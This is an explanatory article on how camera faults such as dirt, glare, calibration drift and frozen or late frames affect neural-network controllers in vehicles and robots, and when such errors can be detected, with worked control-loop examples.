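# How camera errors affect AI controllers, and when they can be detected

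## What is a camera-based controller, and when is a sensor error observable?

A camera-based controller is a computer system that uses camera images to control a machine's movements. Robotaxis and driver-assistance systems use such controllers to steer and brake, drones use them to hold a course, and robot arms use them to reach for objects. In most recent systems, a neural network interprets the images, and engineers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Dirt on the lens, low sun or a stalled data cable can make the images misrepresent the scene, but the network usually still produces an output. Whether an error in that output can be detected from information in the system depends partly on observability, a concept that control engineers have used since about 1960.

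### From light to action

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into five parts: the lens, the camera body, the Bayer filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor. Light passes through the lens onto the sensor, a silicon chip with a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the photons that hit it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. The cells cannot tell colours apart, so the Bayer filter covers each one with a red, green or blue tint, in blocks of two green cells, one red and one blue. Each pixel therefore starts with only one measured colour. The image signal processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so about two thirds of the colour values are estimates even when the camera is working correctly. The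 processor also reduces noise, corrects lens distortion and compresses the image.

The finished frame travels over a data link to a computer, often with a timestamp of when the camera took it. There the model turns the frame into an estimate or a command, and the actuators (the motors that turn a steering column, a rotor or a joint) carry out the command. Engineers call this a closed loop because the machine's movement changes what the camera sees in the next frame. Tesla's driving system repeats the cycle about 36 times a second, or once every 27.7 milliseconds, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. An error in one frame may disappear with the next, or it may affect later frames by changing how the machine moves.

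Faults in the data link can cause as much trouble as faults in the optics. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes the sixth flight of Ingenuity, a small helicopter on Mars, in May 2021. The helicopter's downward-looking camera took 30 pictures a second. About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost one frame, and every later frame arrived with a wrong timestamp. The helicopter began to swing back and forth, sometimes tilting more than 20 degrees, until it landed about five metres from its target.

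### Modular and end-to-end control

A camera-based controller can turn images into actions in two ways. In a modular system, one component estimates the state of the world from sensor data, and others decide what to do. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical driving version as a sequence of sensing, localisation on a map, perception of objects, prediction of their movements, path planning, and control of steering and brakes. An end-to-end system replaces this sequence with a single trained model that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration.

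*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the end-to-end idea to ALVINN, a road-following vehicle from 1989. Its network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser grid from a laser range finder, passed them through 29 hidden units, and output a turn between sharp left and sharp right. Tesla adopted this design for its consumer system in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network.

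A modular system produces an intermediate estimate, such as "0.4 metres right of the lane centre", that an engineer or another program can check for camera errors. As Kapse notes, this makes it easier to trace a malfunction to one module, although the error still affects later modules, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. In an end-to-end system, the source of a bad decision is hard to locate. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, recalling that the company's earlier modular approach "was so much easier to debug". Tesla gave it up because codifying human values by hand proved too difficult.

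The contrast is one of degree. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, since many current systems keep intermediate maps, object lists or predicted trajectories inside the trained model. An inspector may be able to read these intermediate quantities, but the designers shaped them to produce good driving, and they can serve that purpose even if neither a person nor a second sensor can check them.

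### The notation

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, set out the modular case in a compact form. The state x is the list of numbers that describe the machine at one moment, for instance a car's distance from the lane centre and its sideways speed. The action u is the command to the actuators. With k counting time steps, the state changes according to

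xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Hwₖ

Here A describes how the machine moves if nobody touches the controls, B describes what the commands do, and Hw stands for outside disturbances such as gusts of wind. The camera produces an image

zₖ = q(xₖ)

where q is the entire physical process that turns a position in the world into a picture. Nobody can write q down as a formula. The perception map p, usually a neural network, works in the other direction and recovers part of the state from the image:

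yₖ = p(zₖ) = Cxₖ + eₖ

The matrix C picks out the part of the state that the map should output, and e is the perception error. The controller computes u from the measurements y up to that moment. Dean and colleagues call the perception map, together with a bound on its errors, a "virtual sensor" because the controller uses y like a reading from an ordinary instrument.

If a car is 0.4 metres right of the lane centre and the network reports 0.1 metres, then Cx is 0.4, y is 0.1 and e is −0.3, so the controller responds to only a quarter of the real deviation. The controller receives y but cannot calculate e without the true position, and if it had the true position, it would not need the camera to measure it. Any method of detecting camera errors during operation must therefore rely on indirect evidence about e.

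A camera fault enters these equations through q. With mud on the lens, the same position yields a different picture. The perception map doesn't change after training, so its output shifts and e changes. Even without a fault, e is rarely zero, because an unusual road or an odd shadow can also cause errors in the network's output. These errors don't behave like the random noise that textbook methods assume, so Dean and colleagues replace the usual bell-curve model of sensor noise with a limit on how large the error can get.

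A fully end-to-end system computes an action from the image and any other inputs without producing an intermediate y, so the perception error can't be measured separately. A researcher can instead run the same model on a clean image and a faulty image of the same scene and compare the two actions. This is easy in a simulator but seldom possible on a road.

### Fault, perception error and failure

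*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for problems in computer systems. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of the error. For a camera-based controller, the fault is the physical or electronic cause of a problem in the camera or its data path, such as a dirty lens. The error is the perception error, e in the equations above. The failure is the harmful outcome for the whole machine, such as leaving the lane or dropping an object.

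A fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, so a scratch in a corner of the image that has no effect on the network's output would be dormant. They also stress that many errors never become failures, because some redundancy catches them or new data overwrite them first. On Ingenuity, the lost frame and the shifted timestamps were the fault, and the wrong estimates of position, speed and tilt were the error. The failure would have been a crash, which NASA says was avoided because of the designers' wide stability margin and their decision to ignore the camera during the last moments of descent.

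A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. This is why Ceccarelli and Secci refer to camera "failures", while someone studying the whole car would call them faults.

### Observability

The Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability into control theory. A system is observable if its inputs and outputs over some stretch of time are enough to work out its internal state. For example, a passenger on a train with the blinds down and only a speedometer to read always knows the speed but can never work out the location. A train that left a different town with the same pattern of speeds would give the same readings, so position is unobservable. If the passenger raises a blind and can see the kilometre posts, position becomes observable. Speed is then observable even without the speedometer, because the passenger can calculate it using two posts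 and a watch. For linear systems, a calculation on the matrices A and C, known as the rank test, determines whether the system is observable.

The same reasoning applies to errors. Suppose the speedometer reads five per cent low. A passenger with the blinds down can't tell, because the reading is plausible and rises and falls as it should. If the passenger can see the posts, they can time the train over a few kilometres and calculate the size of the error. A sensor error is observable when someone could work it out from the recorded readings and commands. This depends at least as much on what else the machine measures as on the faulty sensor.

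Detecting a fault is often easier than working out the error. A completely black image is a strong sign of trouble, but it does not contain the car's position, so the size of the perception error stays unknown. Fault engineers count a fault as detectable if some test can tell faulty from normal operation better than chance. (Control textbooks also use "detectable" in a technical sense, for systems in which any unobservable part of the state dies away by itself.)

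### Residuals and fault detection

Engineers usually look for faults in one of two ways. They search a signal for known signs of trouble, or they predict what a sensor should report and compare. The difference between report and prediction is the residual. If x̂ is the controller's current estimate of the state, carried forward from earlier measurements and commands, the residual is

rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ = C(xₖ − x̂ₖ) + eₖ

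An alarm sounds when the residual exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms from ordinary noise. The steps after detection are isolation, which means finding the faulty component, and then recovery, for example by switching to a spare sensor.

The simplest check compares two sensors that measure the same thing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, gives the example of two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and enters a safe state. The standard uses the example to show that the check misses the error if both sensors go wrong in the same way, because the difference stays below 5 °C.

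The right-hand side of the equation shows that a residual is the sum of the error in the controller's own estimate and the error in the measurement, so you cannot tell from the residual alone how much comes from each. The controller normally treats the residual as error in its estimate and corrects the estimate accordingly. Ingenuity's navigation software predicted where known ground features should appear in each picture, compared that with where they did appear, and used the difference to adjust its estimates. Once the timestamps were wrong, the predictions referred to the wrong moment. The resulting mismatch appeared in the residuals, but the software treated it as motion and kept correcting for errors that did not exist. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars helicopter lands safely after serious inflight anomaly* reports, citing the chief pilot Håvard Grip, that the algorithm had not registered the change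 in timing.

### Three places where an error may show

Evidence of a camera error can appear in the image, in the controller's outputs, or in the wider system. An image may be black, blurred or streaked with dirt. With most of the faults that Ceccarelli and Secci list, the camera still delivers an altered image, which can be examined. In the outputs, the error may show up as jerky steering or a gripper that opens and closes without reason.

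The wider system includes other sensors, stored logs and people. Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar (a laser range finder) and radar, whose readings can conflict with a camera's. Tesla's robotaxi relies on cameras alone to perceive the road, which leaves fewer independent measurements to compare. In the supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the driver watches the road directly, so a dirty camera lens does not affect the driver's view, though a human reacts far more slowly than a loop running 36 times a second. Logs may show what happened, usually after the event. Engineers on Earth found Ingenuity's oscillation in the flight data after the helicopter had landed.

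An error can be observable in one signal but not in others. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In one simulated condition, they froze the camera on the robot's wrist, so the model kept receiving the same old frame. The frame itself was undamaged. For the first 20 steps, about one second, the movement commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as commands computed from live images, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 1.00 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By steps 50 to 79, the similarity had dropped to around zero. During the first second, the error was hard to detect from a single image or from the commands, but the arm's joint sensors were already recording movement that should have appeared in the wrist camera's images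 and did not.

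## What goes wrong in a camera, and what does it do to the image?

A frozen wrist camera is one of several dozen possible camera faults. Some faults, such as mud on the lens, spoil part of the image. Others leave every pixel sharp and correctly coloured but misrepresent where objects are or when they were there. How hard a fault is to notice depends largely on how much of the image it affects, how quickly it sets in, and whether the image still looks plausible.

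### A catalogue of faults

In 2020, Ceccarelli and Secci listed 26 failure modes for a front-facing vehicle camera, and several later studies build on their list. They used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a device part by part and write down how each part can fail, why, and what happens to the output. Seven of the failure modes affect only the lens: wrong brightness, blur, breakage, a broken vibration damper, dirt, flare and rain. Another seven can affect the lens or the camera body: condensation, heat, sand, ice, water, salt corrosion and wind. Six occur in the image signal processor, four in the image sensor, and one each in the Bayer filter and the electrical supply.

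Several of these causes produce the same image. A broken vibration damper blurs the image just as an out-of-focus lens does, and dust on the sensor looks much like dirt on the lens. *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only 13 visible effects. An engineer with only the image can often identify the effect without knowing which part to replace.

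Ceccarelli and Secci found a known remedy for almost every individual failure, but no coordinated approach to all of them. Sealed casings and heated lenses prevent some failures. Software can partly undo others, for example by sharpening a blurred image or painting over raindrops. A black image, a broken lens or a stalled processor can be detected, but the original picture is difficult or impossible to recover. The method normally ends with a risk rating for each failure, but the researchers left the ratings out because they had no reference data.

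Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the catalogue to lidar and radar and sorted faults by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They also released software that simulates 94 faults, 41 of them in cameras, most at four levels of severity, from mild to extreme. Nobody has yet matched these levels to measurements from damaged sensors, so a simulated crack labelled "severe" may be milder or worse than a typical real one.

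The table sorts the main camera faults by the three properties above.

| Fault | Part of the image affected | Onset | Does the picture look plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt, mud, insects | Patches | Gradual, or sudden after a splash | Often, if the layer is thin |
| Raindrops | Small patches that change | Sudden | Yes, as a rainy view |
| Fog | Everything, distant objects most | Usually gradual | Yes |
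| Glare and flare | Around a light source, sometimes everything | Sudden | Partly |
| Defocus | Most or all of it | Gradual or sudden | Yes, but soft |
| Condensation | Large areas | Within minutes | Yes, as a misty view |
| Calibration drift | Everything, by a small shift | Gradual, or sudden after a knock | Yes, completely |
| Noise | Everything | Varies with light and temperature | Yes, but grainy |
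| Dead pixels | Single points | Sudden and permanent | Yes |
| Image-processing error | Usually everything | Sudden | Depends on the step that fails |
| Late or frozen frame | Everything | Sudden | Yes, completely |
| Black frame | Everything | Sudden | No |

### Dirt, water and fog

Mud, dust and road debris build up on a car's camera lenses and gradually cover parts of the view, according to *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset of artificially soiled driving images. The dirt usually looks blurred, because a camera focused on the road cannot also focus on dirt on its own lens. A speck smaller than the lens opening blocks only some of the light heading for each pixel, so it dims a soft-edged patch of the image, while a clot of mud larger than the opening can black the patch out. Dust on the image sensor itself casts small, mostly circular shadows that are most visible against light colours.

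A raindrop acts as an extra lens, bending light so that the part of the image it covers shows a distorted piece of the scene. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reviews the remedies: coatings that change how water settles, temporary sprays, and an ultrasonic cleaner that shakes the drops off. The cleaner costs more than 100 euros, serves only one camera and needs its own power supply, so the paper proposes air pressure instead.

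Researchers have few images of real dirt. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes scarce data as the common obstacle in the field and lists WoodScape, from the car-parts supplier Valeo, as the first published soiling dataset. Many researchers instead paste pictures of dirt or drops over clean images. Ceccarelli and Secci tested FastBox, a program that finds cars in images, with five rain overlays. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how completely and accurately it finds the cars, was 87 on clean images and between 38 and 87 with rain, depending on the overlay. A single figure for the effect of rain therefore means little unless the size and number of the drops are also given.

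Fog lies outside the camera, and the safety standard ISO 21448 treats its effects as a performance limitation of the sensor and not as a fault. The image still departs from what the model expects, which is why Possenti and colleagues include weather in their catalogue. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, uses the standard formula to create foggy training images:

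I' = I t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness an object would have in clear air, and I' is the brightness the camera records. A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object, and β describes how dense the fog is. The quantity t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with distance, while the fog adds more of its own light. At t = 1 the picture is clear, and at t = 0 the camera records only fog.

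Fog adds the same amount of light to any two things at the same distance, so the difference in brightness between them is multiplied by t. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which contrast has dropped to 2 per cent, so β is 3.912 divided by the visibility, or about 0.039 per metre when visibility is 100 metres. Suppose a car and the road beside it differ by 50 brightness levels out of 255 in clear air. In this fog, the difference is 23 levels at 20 metres and 10 at 40 metres. At 80 metres it is 2, which ordinary sensor noise can hide, even though the road near the camera still looks normal. Real fog is uneven, so *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) varies its density across the image.

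### Glare, flare and saturation

Each pixel of the image sensor can record brightness only up to a maximum, often 255. Headlights or the sun push pixels past that limit, and the camera clips the value to the maximum. Two surfaces that would have measured 300 and 900 are both recorded as 255, and no later processing can tell them apart. According to *Saturation-Aware Space-Variant Blind Image Deblurring* (2026), reflections and scattering inside the camera also spread the light to neighbouring pixels, so a small lamp brightens an area much larger than itself.

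This stray light takes two forms, according to *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025), a study of cameras on spacecraft. Flares are distinct shapes that extend from the light source, and glare is a diffuse veil. The source can lie slightly outside the picture, so an image may suffer from the sun without containing it. The flare model in *Simulating Refractive Distortions* makes the damage easy to follow:

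I' = min(255, I + 255 b m)

Here b sets the strength of the flare, and m falls from 1 at its centre towards 0 further out. Objects remain visible with weaker contrast where the sum stays below 255, and disappear where it reaches 255. The added light does not depend on an object's distance, as it does in fog, so glare can hide a pedestrian ten metres away as easily as a distant car.

*PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency-vehicle lights affect driver-assistance cameras, lists manufacturing imperfections and microscopic scratches from everyday use among the causes of lens flare. Flashing lights also make the flare change from frame to frame. Lens hoods and anti-reflective coatings reduce stray light. Sensors with a wide dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light they can record, saturate at higher light levels. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics*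 (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026) gives 120 to 150 decibels as typical for automotive sensors of this kind, and 120 decibels is a ratio of a million to one.

Better optics do not help when glare comes from the road surface. The camera records the light correctly, but the light carries little or no information about where the lane is. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how low sun ahead of the car washes out lane markings, especially white and dashed ones. After rain, the wet surface reflects like a mirror and can hide the markings completely. Streetlights cause similar problems at night.

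### Defocus and condensation

A focused lens gathers the light from one point of the scene onto one point of the sensor. If the lens shifts, that light spreads over a small disc, and each pixel mixes in light from its neighbours. Fine detail disappears first, so distant objects are vulnerable because they cover few pixels. A failed focusing mechanism can cause this blur, and extreme heat can evaporate the lubricant on the moving parts. Motion blur looks similar but occurs when the camera or an object moves during the exposure. People cope with blur better than many networks do. When Ceccarelli and Secci averaged each pixel over a 10-by-10 block, a person could still make out the vehicles, but none of the six detectors they tested scored above 60.

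Condensation forms when the outside temperature drops sharply. Droplets on the lens scatter light and create halos around bright objects. The image looks foggy, but real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, while a film on the lens obscures both equally. Moisture inside the camera body can also stop the camera from working.

Lens faults can also reinforce each other. Possenti and colleagues describe a small crack that lets in moisture, so that the crack and the condensation together distort the light in a pattern that keeps changing. They expect tests designed for single faults to miss such combinations, because the result can resemble ordinary variation in the scene. These are predictions, based on reasoning about pairs of known faults rather than on studies of damaged cameras.

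### Misalignment and calibration drift

To turn pixels into positions, software needs measurements of the camera's location, its direction and how its lens bends light. Engineers take these measurements in a process called calibration and store them. If the camera later moves in its mount, the stored measurements are wrong, even though image quality is unchanged. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this movement in production vehicles to vibration, thermal expansion and settling. Possenti and colleagues add that a shock or a repair can shift a camera abruptly. They consider slow drift particularly insidious, because the system keeps operating while its sensors' measurements gradually stop agreeing.

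A simple distance estimate shows how much a small rotation matters. On a flat road, a camera at height h sees the point where an object touches the ground at some angle below the horizon. The distance is

d = h / tan(angle below the horizon)

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and an object is 40 metres away, the ray from the camera to the foot of the object points about 2.0 degrees below horizontal. If the camera has tipped up by 0.5 degrees and the software does not correct for it, the object appears lower in the image, and the software calculates an angle of 2.5 degrees and a distance of 32 metres. If the camera has instead tipped down by 0.5 degrees, the software calculates an angle of 1.5 degrees and a distance of 53 metres. The second error is more dangerous for a car that must brake, because the obstacle is closer than the software estimates.

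| True distance | Angle below the horizon | Estimate, camera tipped up 0.5° | Estimate, camera tipped down 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.0° | 9.4 m | 10.7 m |
| 20 m | 4.0° | 18 m | 23 m |
| 40 m | 2.0° | 32 m | 53 m |
| 80 m | 1.0° | 53 m | 160 m |

This is almost invisible in the image. In the driving images that Possenti and colleagues used, which came from a five-megapixel camera, half a degree moves the whole scene by about 13 of the 2,048 rows.

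*Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (Szulc and Iwanowski, 2026) derives the general rule for fixed monitoring cameras, and the same geometry applies to a car. If v is the pixel row where an object meets the ground and v₀ is the row of the horizon, the object's distance d is approximately K / (v − v₀), where K is a constant that depends on the camera. A small error ε in v₀ then changes the distance by about (ε/K)d². For a camera at height h with a pitch error of δ radians, this becomes δd²/h, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the error. Half a degree is 0.0087 radians, which at 40 metres gives an error of about 10 metres. The exact error is 8 or 13 metres, depending on the direction of the pitch error.

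A hill has the same effect as a tilted camera, since the formula assumes a flat road. *CHARM3R* (2025), a method for locating objects in 3D from a single camera, includes the pitch angle in its version of the equation, so only the unknown part of a tilt causes a distance error.

*MambaFusion* (2026) cites earlier work for 0.5 degrees as a realistic amount of drift in vehicles on the road. Its system, which combines camera and lidar data, kept at least 96.7 per cent of its normal detection score when the cameras were rotated by that amount. But the test left the lidar data unchanged, so the system still had correct distances from a second sensor, which a camera-only system lacks.

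Some misalignment also changes quickly. Jiang and colleagues measured two cameras 1.2 metres apart on a car on a highway and found that the angles between them changed with every frame. The bending angle of a mount grows with the square of its length, so a one-metre mount is 100 times as sensitive to shaking as a ten-centimetre one. Jiang and colleagues work for NODAR, a company that sells software to correct this, but the scaling follows from ordinary beam mechanics. A fast wobble around the correct angle partly averages out over several frames, unlike a permanent shift.

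A neural network can learn something close to the flat-road formula. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) found that MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from one picture, judged the distance of obstacles by their vertical position. The researchers cropped images at different heights to imitate a camera tilt of up to two or three degrees. The network's depth map reflected only about 71 per cent of the change, and its estimated distances to obstacles shifted. It had evidently picked up only part of the tilt from the scene.

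Tilt barely affects some other distance cues. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) calculates distance from the height in the image of the characters on a number plate, because their true size is known. When the camera is pitched by 3 degrees, a one-degree error in the assumed pitch changes the calculated distance by only 0.09 per cent. If the camera's pitch drifted, the two methods would therefore give different distances for the same car in the same image.

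### Noise, dead pixels, heat and ageing

Every image contains noise because light arrives as individual photons. A cell that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100 between exposures, or 1 per cent, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. Dark scenes are therefore grainy even when the sensor works perfectly. Heat adds noise by releasing electrons without any light, and the electronics add some when they read out the charge.

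Damage to the sensor tends to be permanent. Dead pixels stay black or bright in the same place in every frame, and banding covers the image with parallel lines. Lidar lasers can burn bright lines into a sensor, though Ceccarelli and Secci consider this very rare. Isolated defects did little harm in their tests on still images. With 500 black pixels scattered across the image, the worst-affected detector's score dropped from 88 to 84.

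### Image-processing errors

The image signal processor can spoil a picture even when the lens and sensor work properly. If it fails to fill in the colours missing at each pixel, the image becomes a mosaic with a green tint, because the Bayer filter has more green cells than red or blue. If it does not correct for the way the lens bends each colour differently, coloured fringes, mostly purple, appear along edges. Without distortion correction, a wide-angle lens makes objects bulge and changes their proportions. A wrong white balance tints the whole image warm or cool.

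People can't reliably judge how much such an image will affect a network by how bad it looks to them. In the tests by Ceccarelli and Secci, FastBox's score averaged 86 across 36 pictures of dirt, almost the same as on clean images. Mild colour fringes cut its score to 23, and strong fringes with blur cut it to less than 1. Removing the colours pushed most of the six detectors below 10, although people can easily find cars in a black-and-white photograph. None of the detectors had seen colour changes of this kind in training, so their training may explain the result as much as the fault does.

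### Dropped, late, frozen and black frames

An image can also be damaged or lost between the processor and the controller. A lost data packet may cut off part of the frame, such as the lower half, which shows the road just ahead. A crash in the camera's control software can stop new images from arriving until the software is restarted. In the meantime, the controller receives nothing, a black frame, or repeated copies of the last good frame, depending on the design.

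A late frame is harder to recognise than a black one because it is a normal picture of an earlier moment. Possenti and colleagues simulate delays of one to eight frames, which at ten frames a second means 0.1 to 0.8 seconds. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels between 3 and 22 metres in that time. If the image freezes, that distance keeps growing for as long as the machine moves. While the machine and everything in view stand still, a frozen image differs from a live one only in noise, so the freeze causes no perception error until something moves.

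Timestamps and frame counters can expose these faults, provided that the fault has not corrupted them too, as it did on Ingenuity.

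## How does an image error become a wrong action?

A controller turns the perception map's output into a command within one cycle, so a perception error becomes a wrong action almost at once. How much harm the error does depends on feedback, because each action changes the next image. According to the lecture *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020), feedback weakens disturbances and makes good systems from bad components, but it also carries measurement noise into the system and may cause instability.

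### One loop, four errors

Take a car that keeps its lane by camera. Let x be its distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, and let the controller correct the position 20 times a second:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, uₖ = −K yₖ, yₖ = xₖ + eₖ

The gain K is 0.2, so at each step the car moves sideways by a fifth of the measured offset. Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives

xₖ₊₁ = 0.8 xₖ − 0.2 eₖ

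Without errors, the offset shrinks by 20 per cent per step, so a car that starts one metre off centre is within ten centimetres after 11 steps, or about half a second. A perception error e adds −0.2e to the command. A real car has to turn before it can move sideways, which adds lag, so this loop tolerates delay better than a real car would.

Suppose first that the camera has turned slightly in its mount and the perception map always reports an offset 0.3 metres too large. The car starts in the centre, but the first reading is 0.3, so the controller moves the car 0.06 metres to the left. The next reading is 0.24, and the car moves another 0.048 metres. After one second the car is 0.297 metres left of the centre and the reading is 0.003. From then on the measured offset stays practically zero, while the true offset equals the bias with its sign reversed. A different gain changes how fast the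 car reaches this position but not the position itself. The readings shrink exactly as they would in a car with a correctly mounted camera that started 0.3 metres to the right, so they contain no sign of the fault.

The usual remedy for a lasting offset does not correct for camera bias. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) describes a controller that estimates a constant disturbance and steers to cancel it. In simulated high-speed cornering with a single camera, this removed almost all of the steady error that the road's curvature would otherwise cause. But in Lee's equations, the disturbance affects the car's motion but not the camera's output. Such a controller drives the measured offset to zero, so a biased camera would still leave the car off centre by the full bias.

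If the error is instead random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and independent from one frame to the next, each error moves the car by only a fifth of its size, and later errors are as likely to push the car back as further out. In the long run, the variance of the car's position is K/(2 − K) times the variance of the error. With K = 0.2, that is one ninth, so the car's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a third of the error's.

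In the third case, the image freezes when the reading is 0.1 metres. Because the reading never changes, the controller keeps moving the car 0.02 metres to the left at every step, 20 times a second, which is 0.4 metres a second. The car passes the lane centre after a quarter of a second. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, the wheels reach the line after about 2.4 seconds. After five seconds the car is at −1.9 metres, and the perception error has grown from zero to two metres. A black image has the same effect if the network returns a constant value for it. If that constant is zero, the car holds its course until a crosswind or a bend moves it, and the controller does not correct the change.

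Finally, let every image arrive d steps late, so that yₖ = xₖ₋d. The loop becomes xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − K xₖ₋d. This equation has a history outside engineering: Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, studied it in a journal of population biology. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits them and a later author, Kuruklis, with the exact condition for stability, which for this loop is

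0 < K < 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

For a delay of seven steps (0.35 seconds), the limit on the gain is 0.209, just above the loop's gain of 0.2. For eight steps (0.4 seconds), the limit is 0.185, so the loop is unstable. When the car crosses the centre from the right, the images still show it on the right, so the controller keeps pushing it left. By the time the images show the overshoot, the car is well to the left, and the same thing happens in reverse. With a delay of seven steps, the swings take about eight seconds to halve. With eight steps, they double roughly every five seconds, so a ten-centimetre swing grows to 80 centimetres in about 15 seconds. Possenti and colleagues simulated delays of up to 0.8 seconds, twice the delay that makes this loop unstable.

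The same problem occurs in real vehicles. In *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that at 120 kilometres an hour, errors and delays in the measured turning rate can make an autonomous truck follow its path poorly or even oscillate. The truck locates itself by lidar, so the problem isn't limited to cameras. To compensate, they feed the steering and acceleration commands into a model of the truck, which predicts its movement before the sensor readings arrive.

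The gain affects each of the four cases differently:

| Gain K | Time to bring a true 1 m offset below 0.1 m | Constant bias of 0.3 m: final position | Random error of 0.3 m: wander | Frozen at 0.1 m: position after 5 s | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.25 s | −0.3 m | 0.05 m | −0.4 m | 1.5 s |
| 0.2 | 0.55 s | −0.3 m | 0.10 m | −1.9 m | 0.35 s |
| 0.5 | 0.2 s | −0.3 m | 0.17 m | −4.9 m | 0.1 s |

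A cautious controller, with a lower gain K, tolerates more camera error, except for bias, which no gain reduces. It also corrects real deviations more slowly. If a crosswind pushes the car one centimetre per step, it keeps the car 20 centimetres off centre with K = 0.05 and five centimetres off with K = 0.2.

### The time pattern of an error

Errors of the same size move the car by different amounts depending on how quickly they change. An error that alternates between +0.3 and −0.3 metres from frame to frame moves the car by only three centimetres, because each wrong action largely undoes the one before. Independent random errors of that size make the car wander by ten centimetres, or by 25 if they are correlated over about half a second. A constant error moves it the full 30 centimetres. This kind of feedback averages over roughly the last five readings, so it suppresses errors that change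 faster than that and follows errors that change more slowly.

An accuracy score for the perception map, averaged over separate images, therefore measures how large the errors are but not the order in which they occur. All four of these errors have the same root-mean-square size, and a test on shuffled images could not distinguish them.

Lost frames behave similarly, in that their effect depends on how long the controller goes without a new one. Suppose the camera loses every second frame and the controller reuses the previous reading. The offset then falls to 60 per cent of its value over two steps, compared with 64 per cent when every frame arrives, so the loss does no harm. If a new frame arrives only every tenth step, the offset changes sign twice a second without shrinking. If half the frames are lost in five-second blocks, the car can leave its lane during the first block.

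*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Fewer runs ended in a collision when the perception system detected the vehicle ahead more of the time, but increasing detection beyond about 75 per cent of the time made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a related result mathematically. Its model of adaptive cruise control includes two kinds of error: measurement noise, and missed detections that begin and end at random at given average rates. The stability of the control loop depends on these rates but not on the strength of the noise, which only affects how far the car strays from its target once the loop is stable. The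 model assumes that missed detections are unrelated to the car's position, so it fits a loose cable better than low sun on a particular bend.

Some newer tests deliberately vary the time pattern. *Shift & Drift* (2026), a benchmark for driving planners, adds independent noise to the commands in one set of trials and noise correlated over half a second in another. It uses the correlated noise to represent misaligned wheels and crosswinds, whose effects a planner has to compensate for as they accumulate. The noise enters through the commands rather than the camera, but in the worked loop a perception error e has exactly the same effect as a command error of −Ke.

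### Treating the estimate as the truth

The controller in the worked loop uses y as if it were the car's true position. Control engineers design such a controller for a perfect sensor and then connect it to an imperfect one, an approach they call certainty equivalence. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) calculates how much this approach can worsen performance, measured by the worst combined value of deviation from the planned path and command size. If the perception error never exceeds ε, using the estimate increases this value by at most ε times a constant that reflects how strongly the loop reacts to measurement errors. The result requires ε to be small enough that the machine never leaves the region where the perception error stays within ε.

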